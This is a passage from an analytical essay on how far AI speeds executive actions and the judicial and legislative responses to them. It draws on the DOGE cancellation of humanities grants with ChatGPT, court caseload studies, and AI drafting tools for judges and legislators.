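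O'Keefe and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis for research and concede that governments adopt software slowly and clumsily. Speed also matters less when a judge can reverse the action. A court can order an agency to withdraw 1,400 letters, however quickly it sent them, though what happens to the recipients in the meantime is a harder problem.

### Fourteen hundred grants in three weeks

DOGE tested much of this in the spring of 2025 at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, books and archives. The most detailed account is the *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* by McMahon, a federal judge in New York, who drew on emails, spreadsheets and testimony that the government had to hand over.

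Congress authorized the agency's chair to award grants, normally after a council of private citizens has reviewed the applications. The agency had very rarely canceled a grant, and the few cases one senior official could recall involved recipients who had broken the terms of their grants. On March 12, 2025, two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, met the agency's leaders. Both men were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal" and "equality" and sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". On the day of the meeting, Cavanaugh sent Michael McDonald, the acting chair, a list of 1,295 grants awarded under President Biden, with about $322 million unspent.

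The agency's staff had been rating grants for any connection with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which President Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding. Fox used ChatGPT to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "N/A". He gave it 1,162 short descriptions, each with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?", and asked for a yes or no with a brief explanation. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the applications. The answer was yes for a history of the plastics industry's influence on city building codes and for a project honoring Chinese American veterans, but no for a project involving veterans in West Texas.

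Fox copied the answers into the lists he gave McDonald, who did not know that ChatGPT had produced them. On March 31 Fox wrote to McDonald about "pressure from the top". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure and that the message was a tactic to save time. McDonald replied the next day that DOGE should spare grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. Fox sent most of the cancellations on April 2 from addresses outside the agency's official email system. They carried McDonald's signature, which he had not typed. DOGE canceled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, and spared only about 40 from the Biden years.

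This was unlawful executive action, not a coup, and nobody's hold on office depended on it. But officials without legal authority made a decision that Congress had assigned to someone else, and a court then had to undo it. The dates provide a rare measure of how fast each side acted.

| Date | Event | Days from April 2, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| March 12, 2025 | DOGE staff meet the agency's leaders | −21 |
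| April 2, 2025 | Fox sends most of the cancellations | 0 |
| May 1, 2025 | Scholarly associations file the first lawsuit | 29 |
| July 25, 2025 | The court issues a preliminary injunction | 114 |
| December 18, 2025 | The court orders the government to produce a fuller record | 260 |
| May 7, 2026 | The court issues its final ruling | 400 |
| June 17, 2026 | The agency publishes its terms for reinstatement | 441 |

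The response, measured from the cancellations to the final ruling, took about nineteen times as long as the action. That ratio exaggerates how slow courts would be in a coup, because the plaintiffs took a month to sue and judges would probably hear a case about a dissolved legislature sooner than one about book grants.

Much of the delay came from finding out what had happened. The government first produced 27 documents, none of which showed how DOGE had chosen the grants. After McMahon ordered it to complete the record, it produced about 3,700 more, including the first evidence that Fox had used ChatGPT. In July 2025, without that evidence, she had found that the plaintiffs had not shown they would probably win on their claim that DOGE lacked authority, but in May 2026 she ruled for them on it. AI could have helped the plaintiffs' lawyers read those documents in a day, but it could not have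 forced the government to produce them.

### What the court restored

The preliminary injunction protected the grant money but did not get it to the grantees. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2025) suspended the cancellations for grantees in a proposed class action and barred the agency from committing their funds elsewhere before trial. In October 2025 the Authors Guild, a writers' association that had brought one of the lawsuits, told its members that the agency still refused to release more funds during the case. The cancellations remained in effect when McMahon gave her final ruling seven months later.

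She found that they violated the constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the notices. A lawyer for the Authors Guild and other plaintiffs said the ruling reinstated more than $100 million in grants. But McMahon specified that neither her final order nor the earlier injunction required immediate payment.

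Recipients then had to apply to get their grants back. According to the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for Reinstated Awards* (2026), they could submit the form without special permission until November 30, 2026, and processing all the requests could take several months. The agency could refuse a project that had changed too much or no longer had qualified staff. It agreed to extend deadlines and reimburse eligible costs from the intervening period, but would not add money to any grant. Its *Award Reinstatement Instructions* excluded awards that were still pending or at the offer stage in April 2025.

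Some recipients had already lost something that a later payment could not replace. Lee Jasperse, a teaching fellow at the University of Chicago, had won a fellowship at the Massachusetts Historical Society but lost it when DOGE cut the agency funding it depended on. His loss became irreversible early, while the unspent money remained recoverable for more than a year.

The final ruling also did not reopen the agency's closed offices or revive its programs. McMahon had dismissed the claims about them in 2025. The American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS) and its fellow plaintiffs appealed, with argument due on May 29, 2026.

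Courts have continued to disagree with agencies over grants elsewhere, but they have limited power to make an agency pay. An August ruling stopped a mass freeze by the Environmental Protection Agency and others but held that courts could not force the agencies to pay out the grants (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*). In November the Supreme Court declined to take up a dispute over research grants at the University of California (CBS News, *Supreme Court rejects case on Trump's bid to cut research grants*).

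### How much of the speed came from AI

ChatGPT probably saved Fox less than a week. Spending two minutes on each of the 1,162 descriptions would have taken him about 39 hours, and Cavanaugh could have done half of them. Reading the full applications at an hour each would have taken one person 29 working weeks, but ChatGPT did not read them either. DOGE saved those weeks by not reading the applications, and it could have done the same with a keyword search.

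DOGE did not need ChatGPT's answers for every cancellation. McMahon recognized a separate group of recipients whose grants DOGE had ended without marking them as DEI. The list of Biden-era grants that Cavanaugh sent on the first day already had more than half as many grants as DOGE went on to cancel, though not all the same ones.

The slowest step was getting McDonald, the acting chair, to go along. Cavanaugh testified that the work had been "dragging out for two or three weeks" while he and Fox pressed McDonald to agree on a plan. The whole period from first meeting to cancellation was three weeks. McDonald saw that some of the reasons made no sense, but he yielded the day after Fox's message. If he had publicly refused to lend his name, the White House might have replaced him, but a dismissal would have taken time and warned the grant recipients.

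AI may have made it harder for McDonald to resist. It supplied a specific reason for cutting each grant, and his objection accepted that those reasons should decide which grants were cut. He asked DOGE to spare only the grants whose reasons were plainly inadequate. Two inexperienced officials could not easily have written so many explanations in the time they had. In a larger seizure, too, a hesitant official may find it easier to approve a long list with a reason for each item than a demand with no reasons.

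The same spreadsheets, which recorded ChatGPT's answer for each grant, later helped the plaintiffs. McMahon could use them to compare the two veterans' projects directly. She also held that officials who adopt an AI system's classifications are responsible for them, so the government could not blame the software.

The case supports O'Keefe and colleagues' warning that executive action can be completed before a court issues an injunction, but gives much less support to the idea that AI is the reason. DOGE finished 114 days before the court stepped in. Without ChatGPT it might have finished 107 days before, and the recipients would have been no better off. The action was fast because a small team skipped the council's role and the chair did not stop it. AI would become decisive if it could replace officials like McDonald, or if a more careful executive used it to do the reading properly and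 produce decisions that a court would uphold.

### A hundred thousand rules

DOGE had more difficulty with federal regulations. The Washington Post reported in July 2025 that DOGE had built an AI tool to review about 200,000 federal rules and aimed to remove about half of them by January 2026. By March 2026, Bloomberg Law had found at least 17 economically significant deregulatory actions, broadly meaning those with large annual effects on the economy. That count excludes most rules, which are too minor to qualify, but removing half of all federal rules would have involved far more than 17 large ones.

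An agency can cancel a grant with a letter to the recipient. A regulation has the force of law for everyone it covers, and if an agency adopted it through a public procedure, it must usually repeal it through one too. The agency must publish a proposal with its reasons, give the public time to comment, and answer the significant objections. The White House also reviews the more important rules. The repeal usually takes effect at least 30 days after the agency publishes its final decision. If a statute requires the rule, the agency cannot repeal it unless Congress changes the law.

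AI can shorten much of this by comparing a rule with its statute, drafting the proposal and sorting thousands of comments. A large government could manage the human reading that remains. Spending half an hour on each of 100,000 draft repeals would take 50,000 hours, which a thousand officials could complete in less than two weeks. The comment periods could also run at the same time, so 100,000 of them would take no longer than one.

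Giving a reason that will survive in court is harder. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case that McMahon cites, the Supreme Court rejected the repeal of a car safety rule because the agency had not explained it adequately. An agency needs evidence about the particular rule, such as what it costs and what has changed since its adoption. A reader who spends half an hour on a fluent draft will often be unable to tell whether that evidence exists. If the tool misreads a statute and agencies copy the mistake into a thousand repeals, their opponents can use one successful lawsuit as a model for the rest.

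Agencies can sometimes skip public comment by showing "good cause", and in April 2025 Trump directed them to use that exception when repealing rules they considered unlawful. Skipping comment saves months, but a judge who rejects the agency's claim of good cause can reinstate the rule. Businesses that expect this may keep following the old rule, in which case the repeal changes little in practice.

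Bloomberg Law's count cannot show how much each of these steps slowed the program, and agencies may also have had other priorities or too few experienced staff. Still, the contrast with the humanities grants suggests that skipping a step works when the action doesn't depend on other people accepting it. DOGE could ignore the agency's council because the payments stopped as soon as the letters went out, whatever anyone later thought of the reasons. A repeal works only if companies, inspectors and judges treat the rule as gone. A leader could try defying the judges, but would then have to persuade police officers, bankers and civil servants to defy them too.

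## Courts: more filings, and modest gains in judging

Police officers and bankers can side with a judge against a leader only after the judge has ruled. In most power seizures, the ruling that matters would be an interim order issued early in the case, because a final judgment can take months. Lawyers already use AI to write court papers, and some judges use it for research. Whether AI brings the order sooner depends on how much of the wait is spent reading and writing.

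### From evidence to compliance

Suppose a president dismisses the national electoral commission two months before an election, and the opposition goes to court. The case has seven steps.

| Step | What AI can shorten | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Searching documents, comparing statements | Getting documents from the government, finding willing witnesses |
| Complaint | Legal research, drafting | Finding a plaintiff with the right to sue, checking the draft |
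| Motion for an interim order | Finding precedents, drafting | Waiting for the government's answer |
| Hearing | Preparing questions and summaries | Finding time in the judge's calendar, hearing argument |
| Interim order | Research, a first draft | Making the decision |
| Appeal | Drafting briefs, summarizing the record | Waiting for replies, reaching agreement among several judges |
| Compliance | Drafting instructions, tracking whether officials obey | Getting officials to obey |

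Plaintiffs can't search documents they don't have. In the humanities grants case, they learned of ChatGPT's role only after the judge ordered the government to complete its records. American judges usually presume that officials have acted properly, which saves time when the officials are honest. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation (4th edition)* collects remarks by judges who have lost that trust. In a March 2025 case about the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, Judge Amy Berman Jackson wrote that she had "little confidence that the defense can be trusted to tell the truth". A judge who distrusts the government can demand documents and question officials, which takes longer, or rule against it on less evidence, which is quicker. Software can find a contradiction between two sworn statements in seconds, but someone still has to ask the officials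 about it.

An interim order lets a judge act before all the evidence is in. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), which considers how a court might handle a lawsuit to stop experiments at the physics laboratory CERN, describes a lenient version of the test for granting one. The plaintiff need only raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip sharply in their favor. The hearing might take place ten days after the lawsuit begins, leaving the judge little time to master a technical subject. AI could help the judge learn much more in that time, though the hearing would not happen sooner.

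Judges who can't wait ten days can issue a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a hearing. In a deportation case on FindLaw, the government answered on May 7, 2026. On May 15 the court barred it for a week from removing the petitioner, partly to "carefully assess the parties' arguments" and partly to schedule a hearing.

### How quickly judges have acted

American courts have had a lot of practice responding to executive action since January 2025. President Trump has signed 249 executive orders in his second term, compared with 220 in his entire first term, according to Yaradi (2026) in *The Regrettable Rebirth of Irreparable Harm to the Government*. Opponents sued quickly, and Charalambous (2025), in *220 lawsuits in 100 days*, counted more than two new cases a day against the administration.

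Trump signed his order limiting birthright citizenship on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. Just Security's litigation tracker lists a complaint against it from the same day. A federal court in Washington State blocked the order nationwide within days. When the National Institutes of Health cut its payments to universities for research overhead, a court in Massachusetts issued a restraining order on February 10 and a permanent injunction 53 days later.

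The fastest order came in a case about the Alien Enemies Act, an eighteenth-century law that Trump invoked to deport people he accused of belonging to a gang. Judge James Boasberg held an emergency hearing on March 15, 2025, the date of Trump's proclamation. He extended the case to all noncitizens in US custody whom the proclamation covered, and granted a restraining order. He ruled from the bench without first finishing a written opinion, so a tool that drafts opinions would have saved almost no time.

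Challenges to the administration's policies often succeeded in 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions in the First Hundred Days of the Second Trump Administration* (2025) identified 25 cases in which courts blocked a policy for everyone it affected. Above the Law's *Rule By Lawsuit* (2025) examined 327 challenges to executive orders from the first half of 2025 and early August. Judges blocked the order or a related action at least in part in 232 of the 274 cases with a clear outcome, or about 85 percent. Judges appointed by Republican presidents did so in about 77 percent of their cases. Plaintiffs chose where to sue, which raises these figures. The article reports that obstacles often came "within weeks" but doesn't give a typical number of days.

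Faster drafting would probably have done little to speed up these cases. On June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. CASA* that judges had gone too far in protecting people who were not parties to a case. It left class actions available, in which a few plaintiffs represent everyone in the same position. The American Civil Liberties Union filed one against the birthright citizenship order within hours, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. A judge in New Hampshire approved the class and issued a new nationwide injunction on July 10, but delayed its effect for seven days so the government could appeal. The complaint took less than one of the thirteen days between the Supreme Court's ruling and the new injunction, so even instant drafting would have saved only hours.

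That was a large organization with experienced lawyers, who may well have prepared for the ruling. Smaller practices have much less spare capacity. Marc Prokosch, an immigration lawyer in Minnesota, told Law360 that he and a colleague had filed about 20 detention challenges in six weeks, and that he thought he had filed fewer than 20 in the previous 20 years (*Habeas Cases Flood Courts After Immigrant Detention Shift*). Drafting can delay a response when a government takes hundreds of small actions and each victim needs a lawyer. It is much less likely to cause delay when a president dissolves a legislature, because many constitutional lawyers will want the case.

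### What happened to the orders

An early court order helps only if it stays in force. Brief restraining orders are fairly safe because the losing side generally can't appeal them, as Bloomberg Law's *Rare Appeals of Temporary Court Orders Carry Risk for Justices* explains. Longer-lasting injunctions are more exposed to appeal, and Yaradi counted 32 emergency applications by the administration to the Supreme Court.

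The Congressional Research Service's *Nationwide Injunctions and Universal Judicial Relief One Year After Trump v. CASA* (2026) tracked the 34 cases in which courts had issued nationwide injunctions before the *CASA* ruling. A year after the ruling, the cases stood as follows.

| Status on June 27, 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| The nationwide injunction remained in effect | 14 |
| An order protecting a nationwide class had replaced it | 2 |
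| A later ruling had struck down the policy or agency action | 3 |
| The court had narrowed the order to the named plaintiffs | 2 |
| A higher court had suspended the injunction or the class order that replaced it | 3 |
| A court had vacated the injunction | 5 |
| The plaintiffs had dropped the case | 5 |

In 19 of the 34 cases, broad protection had lasted or the policy had ended. The government had clearly regained its freedom to act in eight. Courts had issued another 16 nationwide injunctions since the ruling, though at a slower pace than before.

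Once an interim order is in force, delay can help the defenders. In September 2025 the administration asked the Supreme Court to lift an injunction that kept Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Executive Functions, a newsletter on presidential power, reports that both sides filed papers within a week, but on October 1 the Court deferred its decision until after oral argument in January 2026. Cook kept her job in the meantime. AI could have sped up the briefing but not the three-month wait, and with an earlier hearing she might have lost sooner.

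Delay also favors the government when a higher court lifts an order. In another case, the Supreme Court let the administration cancel education grants while the litigation continued, according to Executive Functions' *The Supreme Court Is Not Cowering Before Trump on the Shadow Docket*. Jenny Breen, a law professor at Syracuse University, told Newsday that the Court's final rulings in such cases will probably come too late to undo some of the effects.

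Appeal judges can act quickly too, by issuing their own injunctions instead of reviewing a lower court's. In *The Courts of Appeals’ Unlawful Injunctions*, Pleters (2026) argues that appeal judges lack clear authority to do this and that such orders "accelerate and degrade judicial output". A hurried ruling based on doubtful authority is also easier for a leader to dismiss as political.

Boasberg's restraining order was about as fast as a court order can be, but it did not protect many of the people it covered. Fortune (2026) reports that judges found the administration had defied rulings by deporting scores of accused gang members to a prison in El Salvador, withholding billions of dollars in foreign aid, and failing to restore programs at the broadcaster Voice of America. The Supreme Court later vacated Boasberg's order, holding that the detainees should have filed habeas petitions, which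 ask a judge to decide whether the government is holding someone lawfully. But it also held that they must get enough notice to file one. The White House says that it complies with lawful rulings and that higher courts have overturned unlawful ones.

The largest count of non-compliance comes from immigration detention. *1,444 Cases* (Pompilio, 2026) identifies many cases in which judges documented the government's failure to follow their orders, more than the 300 listed in April. Part of the increase came from cases the first list had missed. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project adds that the overwhelming majority of failures were missed deadlines for filing documents, some caused by the large number of petitions. A late status report is far less serious than a refusal to release a detainee, but without the report a judge may not know whether the detainee has been released.

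Even a government that obeys a court order can take several days to do so. In Michigan, judges who found a detention unlawful often gave the government a few business days to release the person or provide a bond hearing. Michigan Public (2026), which reviewed reports from about 500 such cases, warns that winning does not guarantee freedom. Software could flag every missed deadline the next morning and save lawyers a lot of checking, but they would still have to go back to the judge.

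A government can also comply on paper and issue a new policy with much the same effect. On March 20, 2026, Judge Paul Friedman blocked the Pentagon's restrictions on reporters. Executive Functions reports that in April he ruled the Pentagon had defied him by bringing them back in a revised policy. AI would make this tactic easier, since officials could have a new version ready an hour after each ruling while the judge needed days to assess it. Rewording a policy is much less likely to get around an order that specifies the result, as Friedman did when he ordered the Pentagon to give reporters access on terms comparable to those they had immediately after his first order.

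### More people suing without lawyers

AI seems to have changed who comes to court more than how fast courts decide. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts from fiscal years 2005 to 2026. They excluded prisoners' petitions, including habeas cases filed by immigration detainees. For years, about 11 percent of the remaining cases involved someone without a lawyer. That share rose to 14.5 percent in 2024 and 16.8 percent in 2025. There were more than 41,000 such cases in 2025, compared with an earlier average of about 23,000 a year.

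Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs, who, unlike defendants, choose to go to court. It was concentrated in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, where a plaintiff can make substantial progress with a clear account of what happened. The share barely changed in patent and securities cases, which require sustained expert work.

Shah and Levy also examined 46 million docket entries, which record each case's filings, orders and hearings. By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158 percent more entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of this increase came from the larger number of cases, but entries per case also rose, from 16.9 to 23.3. Cases with lawyers on both sides also had 23 percent more entries each.

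Yet cases took about as long as before. The share that finished within 180 days stayed within its pre-pandemic range, while the number that finished in that time roughly doubled, to more than 4,000 a quarter. The courts handled this increase without more judges, which only Congress can provide.

To test whether people were using AI, Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year since 2019, some by lawyers and some by people representing themselves. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023, then 1 percent in 2023 and 18 percent in early 2026. They say this doesn't prove AI caused the rise in lawsuits. Everyone got access to the same tools at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without AI. Their conclusion still calls the increase "technology-driven", which goes further than their caveat allows.

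Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise in filings. Filings began to rise in 2021, before ChatGPT, as household debt grew. Self-represented cases also rose by 42 percent between 2008 and 2012, during and after the financial crisis. The largest recent jump came in 2025, when federal agencies were pulling back from suing on behalf of consumers and victims of discrimination. People who would once have relied on those agencies may have gone to court themselves.

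The economic explanation is plausible, and AI may simply have made it easier for people in trouble to file suits they already wanted to file. Georgetown's criticism of the AI detector is weaker. It notes that such tools can mistake human writing for AI and that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite did not cover legal text, but in Shah and Levy's own test the detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 older complaints. Georgetown also objects to calling these plaintiffs a burden, but that label matters less to a court's speed than the number of entries a judge must deal with, and lawyers are adding to that number too.

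*The New Pro Se*, a study presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, found almost the same rise across about 2.8 million filings. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers went from 11.33 to 16.94 percent. The study's measure of AI-style drafting flagged 13.9 percent of the recent complaints that did not use a standard form. The flagged complaints cited more law and were more likely to come from first-time plaintiffs. AI helped people write documents that looked like legal arguments, but it did not give them better cases. Judges dismissed the flagged complaints more often than others, and at an earlier stage.

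A citizen can therefore file a presentable complaint against an unlawful decree more easily than in 2022. If fifty people do so and most lack the right to sue, a judge has to dismiss those cases while the electoral commission is seeking the same order in its own lawsuit, which may be the strongest.

### AI for judges and clerks

The best evidence on how AI affects judges' work comes from Pakistan. Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026), in *Courts of Tomorrow*, randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges, about half the country's total, to three groups. They gave 1,197 judges an assistant called JudgeGPT and training in how to use it for judicial work. Another 180 got JudgeGPT but only a general course on technology and law, and 182 took the general course without JudgeGPT. JudgeGPT combined OpenAI's GPT-4 models with a searchable collection of about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes.

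Official records show the number of resolved cases for each district but not for each judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts by the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the targeted training in March 2024. A district with the median share, about 20 percent, resolved 1,848 more cases that year, an increase of 6.3 percent. Appeals per resolved case did not rise, and judges did not report working longer hours.

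An increase of 6.3 percent is modest for a district, but if it came entirely from the fifth of judges who had the tool, they must have each resolved nearly a third more cases. That is surprisingly large, since judges with targeted training logged in only about 60 times in the first 40 weeks. JudgeGPT may have saved a lot of time at each login, or its users may have helped their colleagues, but something else about those districts could also explain part of the gain. The records cover only one year after the training.

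Training greatly changed how judges used the assistant. Those with targeted training sent it about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had only the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarizing text, and less for open-ended legal questions, whose answers take longer to check. A government that first gives its judges an assistant just after a coup, with no time to train them, shouldn't expect it to help much.

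A pilot project in Brazil tested MIDAS, an AI system that groups similar rulings so that clerks can prepare the resulting summonses or notices in batches. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) compared 37 clerks who had access to MIDAS with 25 who did not, over about six weeks in 2025. Clerks with MIDAS produced 37 percent more documents a day, and the time per document fell from about 16 minutes to 12. The researchers randomly assigned rulings, but not clerks, to the two groups, so differences between the clerks could explain some of the gap.

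These documents put rulings into effect, so MIDAS matters for compliance as well as office costs. But it saves time by finding many similar orders, and would therefore probably save little on a judge's order to reinstate an electoral commission. That order would likely be the only one of its kind that year, and a clerk could prepare the notice in 15 minutes anyway.

Brazil's courts are closing more cases but still have a large backlog. Since 2020, the number of cases they close has risen by 75 percent, and the number of new suits by 46 percent. Both increases are measured from the first year of the pandemic, and AI is only one of many changes since then. Pierri and colleagues note that the state courts closed more than 30 million cases in 2025 and still ended the year with nearly 58 million pending. At that rate, they would need almost two years to clear the backlog even if nobody filed another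 suit.

American judges have been more cautious. Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their work, but only 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily, mostly for legal research. Judges interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. About a fifth of respondents formally prohibited AI in their chambers, and Shah and Levy say that federal guidance forbids judges to draft opinions with it.

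All these studies measured how many ordinary cases courts decided, and none timed an emergency ruling. Even if Pakistan's 6.3 percent gain came entirely from shortening every case equally, a decision that used to take ten days would still take about nine days and ten hours. That gain is useful, but very small compared with that of a leader whose office work takes a tenth of the time it used to. Letting software make the ruling would save more time, if people accepted the result as binding.

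Emergency cases also leave less for AI to speed up. A judge who clears the calendar, hears argument the same afternoon and rules aloud has already removed most of the delay without AI. AI might improve the ruling by finding a precedent that both sides missed, which could help the order survive an appeal.

### Whether a flood can slow the urgent case

If AI makes lawsuits cheap to file, people could overwhelm a court with them, by accident or on purpose. Supporters of a leader who is seizing power might file thousands of emergency applications to keep judges from reaching the one that matters. The evidence from American courts includes no such attack, but the surge in immigration detention cases shows how a sudden rise in filings affects courts.

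The cause was a policy change in the summer of 2025, when the administration began holding nearly everyone whom immigration officers arrested, without the chance of a bond hearing. Detainees responded by filing habeas petitions. Talbot, Rebala and Astudillo (2026), in *Tracking the Historic Rise of Habeas Cases Filed by Detained Immigrants*, counted 83,328 between January 2025 and late September 2026, with a peak in February 2026. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, which has six active judges, received about 2,400 in three months, most of them with a request for emergency relief. If divided equally, each judge would get about six new cases every working day.

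The delays that followed varied widely. *These Judges Take Months to Decide If Immigrants Have Been Unlawfully Detained* (Astudillo, 2026) analyzed more than 70,000 of the cases. Federal judges in parts of Mississippi and Louisiana usually took three months or more. Judges in Minnesota often decided in less than two weeks despite a sudden surge in cases, and courts in California and Florida with more cases usually closed them within weeks. Volume alone therefore does not explain the delays.

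The quicker courts changed how they worked. Minnesota borrowed judges from Iowa, Idaho, North Dakota and Nebraska, according to The Washington Times (2026). In Georgia, Judge Clay Land told the other judges in his district to order bond hearings immediately for detainees who met criteria from two earlier cases, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Trump’s immigration enforcement push puts pressure on federal courts, judges voice concerns*. Maryland's chief judge barred the government, under certain conditions, from immediately removing people who filed petitions there, which protected them before anyone had studied their cases. In Texas, Judge Lee Rosenthal wrote that she saw no reason to depart from her own earlier decisions or those of dozens of other courts.

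In the Southern District of Mississippi, nearly all the petitions were still open more than six months after the surge began. A lawyer quoted by News From The States complained that the court lacked the procedures other courts used, and that its judges were waiting for a higher court to settle the law. AI would not have changed the decision to wait, because that is a choice about how to judge.

The flood of petitions hurt the government as well. ProPublica found that the US attorney in Minnesota had told a court that his staff were working overtime while the office's civil division was at half its capacity. The petitioners were mostly winning, and Bloomberg Government's *ICE Detainees Successfully ‘Swarm’ Courts Seeking Due Process* (2025) reported that district judges had broadly rejected the new detention policy. Thousands of separate cases forced the government to defend the same weak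 argument each time. Opponents of a power seizure could use this tactic too, but an overworked government lawyer may miss a deadline while the detainee stays in jail.

Triage worked here partly because the petitions were so alike that one ruling could guide hundreds of others. Someone trying to overwhelm a court would prevent this by raising a different issue in every application and claiming that each was urgent. If 500 applications arrived in one day and a judge needed fifteen minutes to reject each, the work would take 125 hours. Twenty judges would need most of a working day, but six would need more than two and a half days, which could be too long in a coup.

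The defenders can simply hear the real case first. A duty judge would recognize the dismissed electoral commission's lawsuit from its first page and could leave the other 500 until the following week. Software could help sort applications by who filed them and what they are trying to stop. It might rank an important case from an unknown plaintiff too low, so someone should skim the cases it sets aside, but that takes far less than fifteen minutes per case.

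*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that institutions receiving large volumes of AI-written submissions set the legal date of each one on arrival, then control how many enter the queue. The arrival date would count for purposes such as filing deadlines, and the institution could promise a decision within a stated time. The paper treats urgent interim relief as time-sensitive and judges' attention as the capacity courts most need to protect. It also warns that overloaded judges might let AI draft decisions without checking them properly. A flood of submissions could therefore do damage even if courts decided every urgent case on time.

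When courts put urgent cases first, other cases wait longer. Chief judges told Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Detention Cases Weigh on Courts, Months After Spike* that decisions in civil cases had been delayed while they dealt with urgent criminal and detention matters. The Eastern District of California also reported significant delays in its other cases, and ABA Journal's *Rising immigration-related caseload is ‘not sustainable,’ federal judges say* describes courts elsewhere setting the same priorities. This would do little to delay the response to a coup, which courts would treat as urgent. It is more dangerous when a leader takes power gradually, because a dispute over a broadcaster's license or the dismissal of one auditor looks like an ordinary civil case and would wait with the others.

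## Legislatures: drafting, bargaining and the vote

A legislature can investigate a disputed license or an auditor's dismissal without waiting for a lawsuit. It can question ministers, withhold money, repeal a law or remove a president. But it can act only when enough members agree, and paperwork is only a small part of reaching agreement.

Suppose a president issues a decree that quietly moves the electoral commission into the interior ministry, and opposition parties want the legislature to reverse it. Members must notice the decree, understand it, draft a bill, bargain for a majority, assemble and vote. The figures below are invented.

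| Step | Days without AI | Days with AI | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 14 | 1 | Someone must take the warning seriously |
| Understanding | 7 | 2 | Members read a summary and ask questions |
| Drafting | 4 | 1 | Lawyers check the text |
| Bargaining | 20 | 18 | Parties want different things |
| Assembling | 7 | 7 | Members wait out the notice period and travel |
| Voting | 1 | 1 | Members debate and vote |
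| Total | 53 | 30 | |

AI cuts the first three steps from 25 days to 4, but the last three only from 28 to 26, so the whole response is about 1.8 times as fast. Much of that gain comes from noticing an obscure decree sooner. If the president had announced it on television, noticing would have taken no time, and AI would have shortened the response from 39 days to 29. If most members support the president, bargaining may never end, so the bargaining row can't be given a number.

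### Cheaper expertise for overseers

The strongest case that AI could bring legislatures large gains is that it could help them notice and understand what is happening. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that agencies have become too complex for their overseers to follow. Members of Congress have small staffs and divide their time among hundreds of subjects. The Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in an air quality standard, processing 700,000 comments and writing a 200-page explanation. Caputo wants AI to make government "scrutable", meaning outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and tell who is responsible for it.

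Caputo proposes a tool for Congress that holds every major rule and the evidence behind it. Staff could ask it which assumptions drive a cost estimate or which words in a statute the agency relies on. It could also alert members when a new rule stretches an agency's powers. Congress often doesn't learn which phrase in a statute matters until someone sues years later.

Software that flags dangerous clauses in bills would help most against a gradual seizure of power. If it flagged a clause that lets a minister dismiss election officials, for example, a single legislator could raise the alarm.

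But the tool could read only what agencies handed over, and Caputo notes that agencies mostly control the records Congress relies on. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether engineers could design the executive's AI to comply with congressional subpoenas automatically, or to report abuses to Congress. That would help oversight much more than better document search. But Congress would probably have to require it by law, and a president planning to exceed their constitutional powers would have strong reason to resist.

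Understanding an agency is also less useful when Congress has fewer ways to protect it. For ninety years, Congress could shield expert agencies from presidential dismissals, but the Supreme Court ended that arrangement in *Trump v. Slaughter* on June 29, 2026. A member of Congress might now learn within an hour that the president plans to replace a regulator, but have no law to stop it. Caputo also concedes that AI can't make legislators oversee agencies if they don't want to.

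### Drafting tools and a 70 percent target

Legislators already use AI to draft laws. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) mentions a 2023 Brazilian law that AI wrote entirely, and a model that the French government built to help parliament consider amendments. By the end of 2024, 20 percent of staff in US state legislatures reported using AI, and another 40 percent were considering it. Schneier and Sanders give no figures for the time saved.

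They worry more about who controls the tools. A member with a trustworthy assistant can turn principles into a bill without relying on lobbyists. But if members' offices mainly use AI to write up what party leaders want, members give away their own power. A party leader who supports a power seizure could then produce the necessary bills faster, and members would grow less used to questioning them.

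The United Arab Emirates has made the boldest promise about speed. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an AI system that would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and regularly suggest amendments. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting* says the system will accelerate lawmaking by up to 70 percent, from research to enactment. That would make lawmaking up to 3.3 times as fast if it means 70 percent less time, but only up to 1.7 times as fast if it means 70 percent more laws in the same time.

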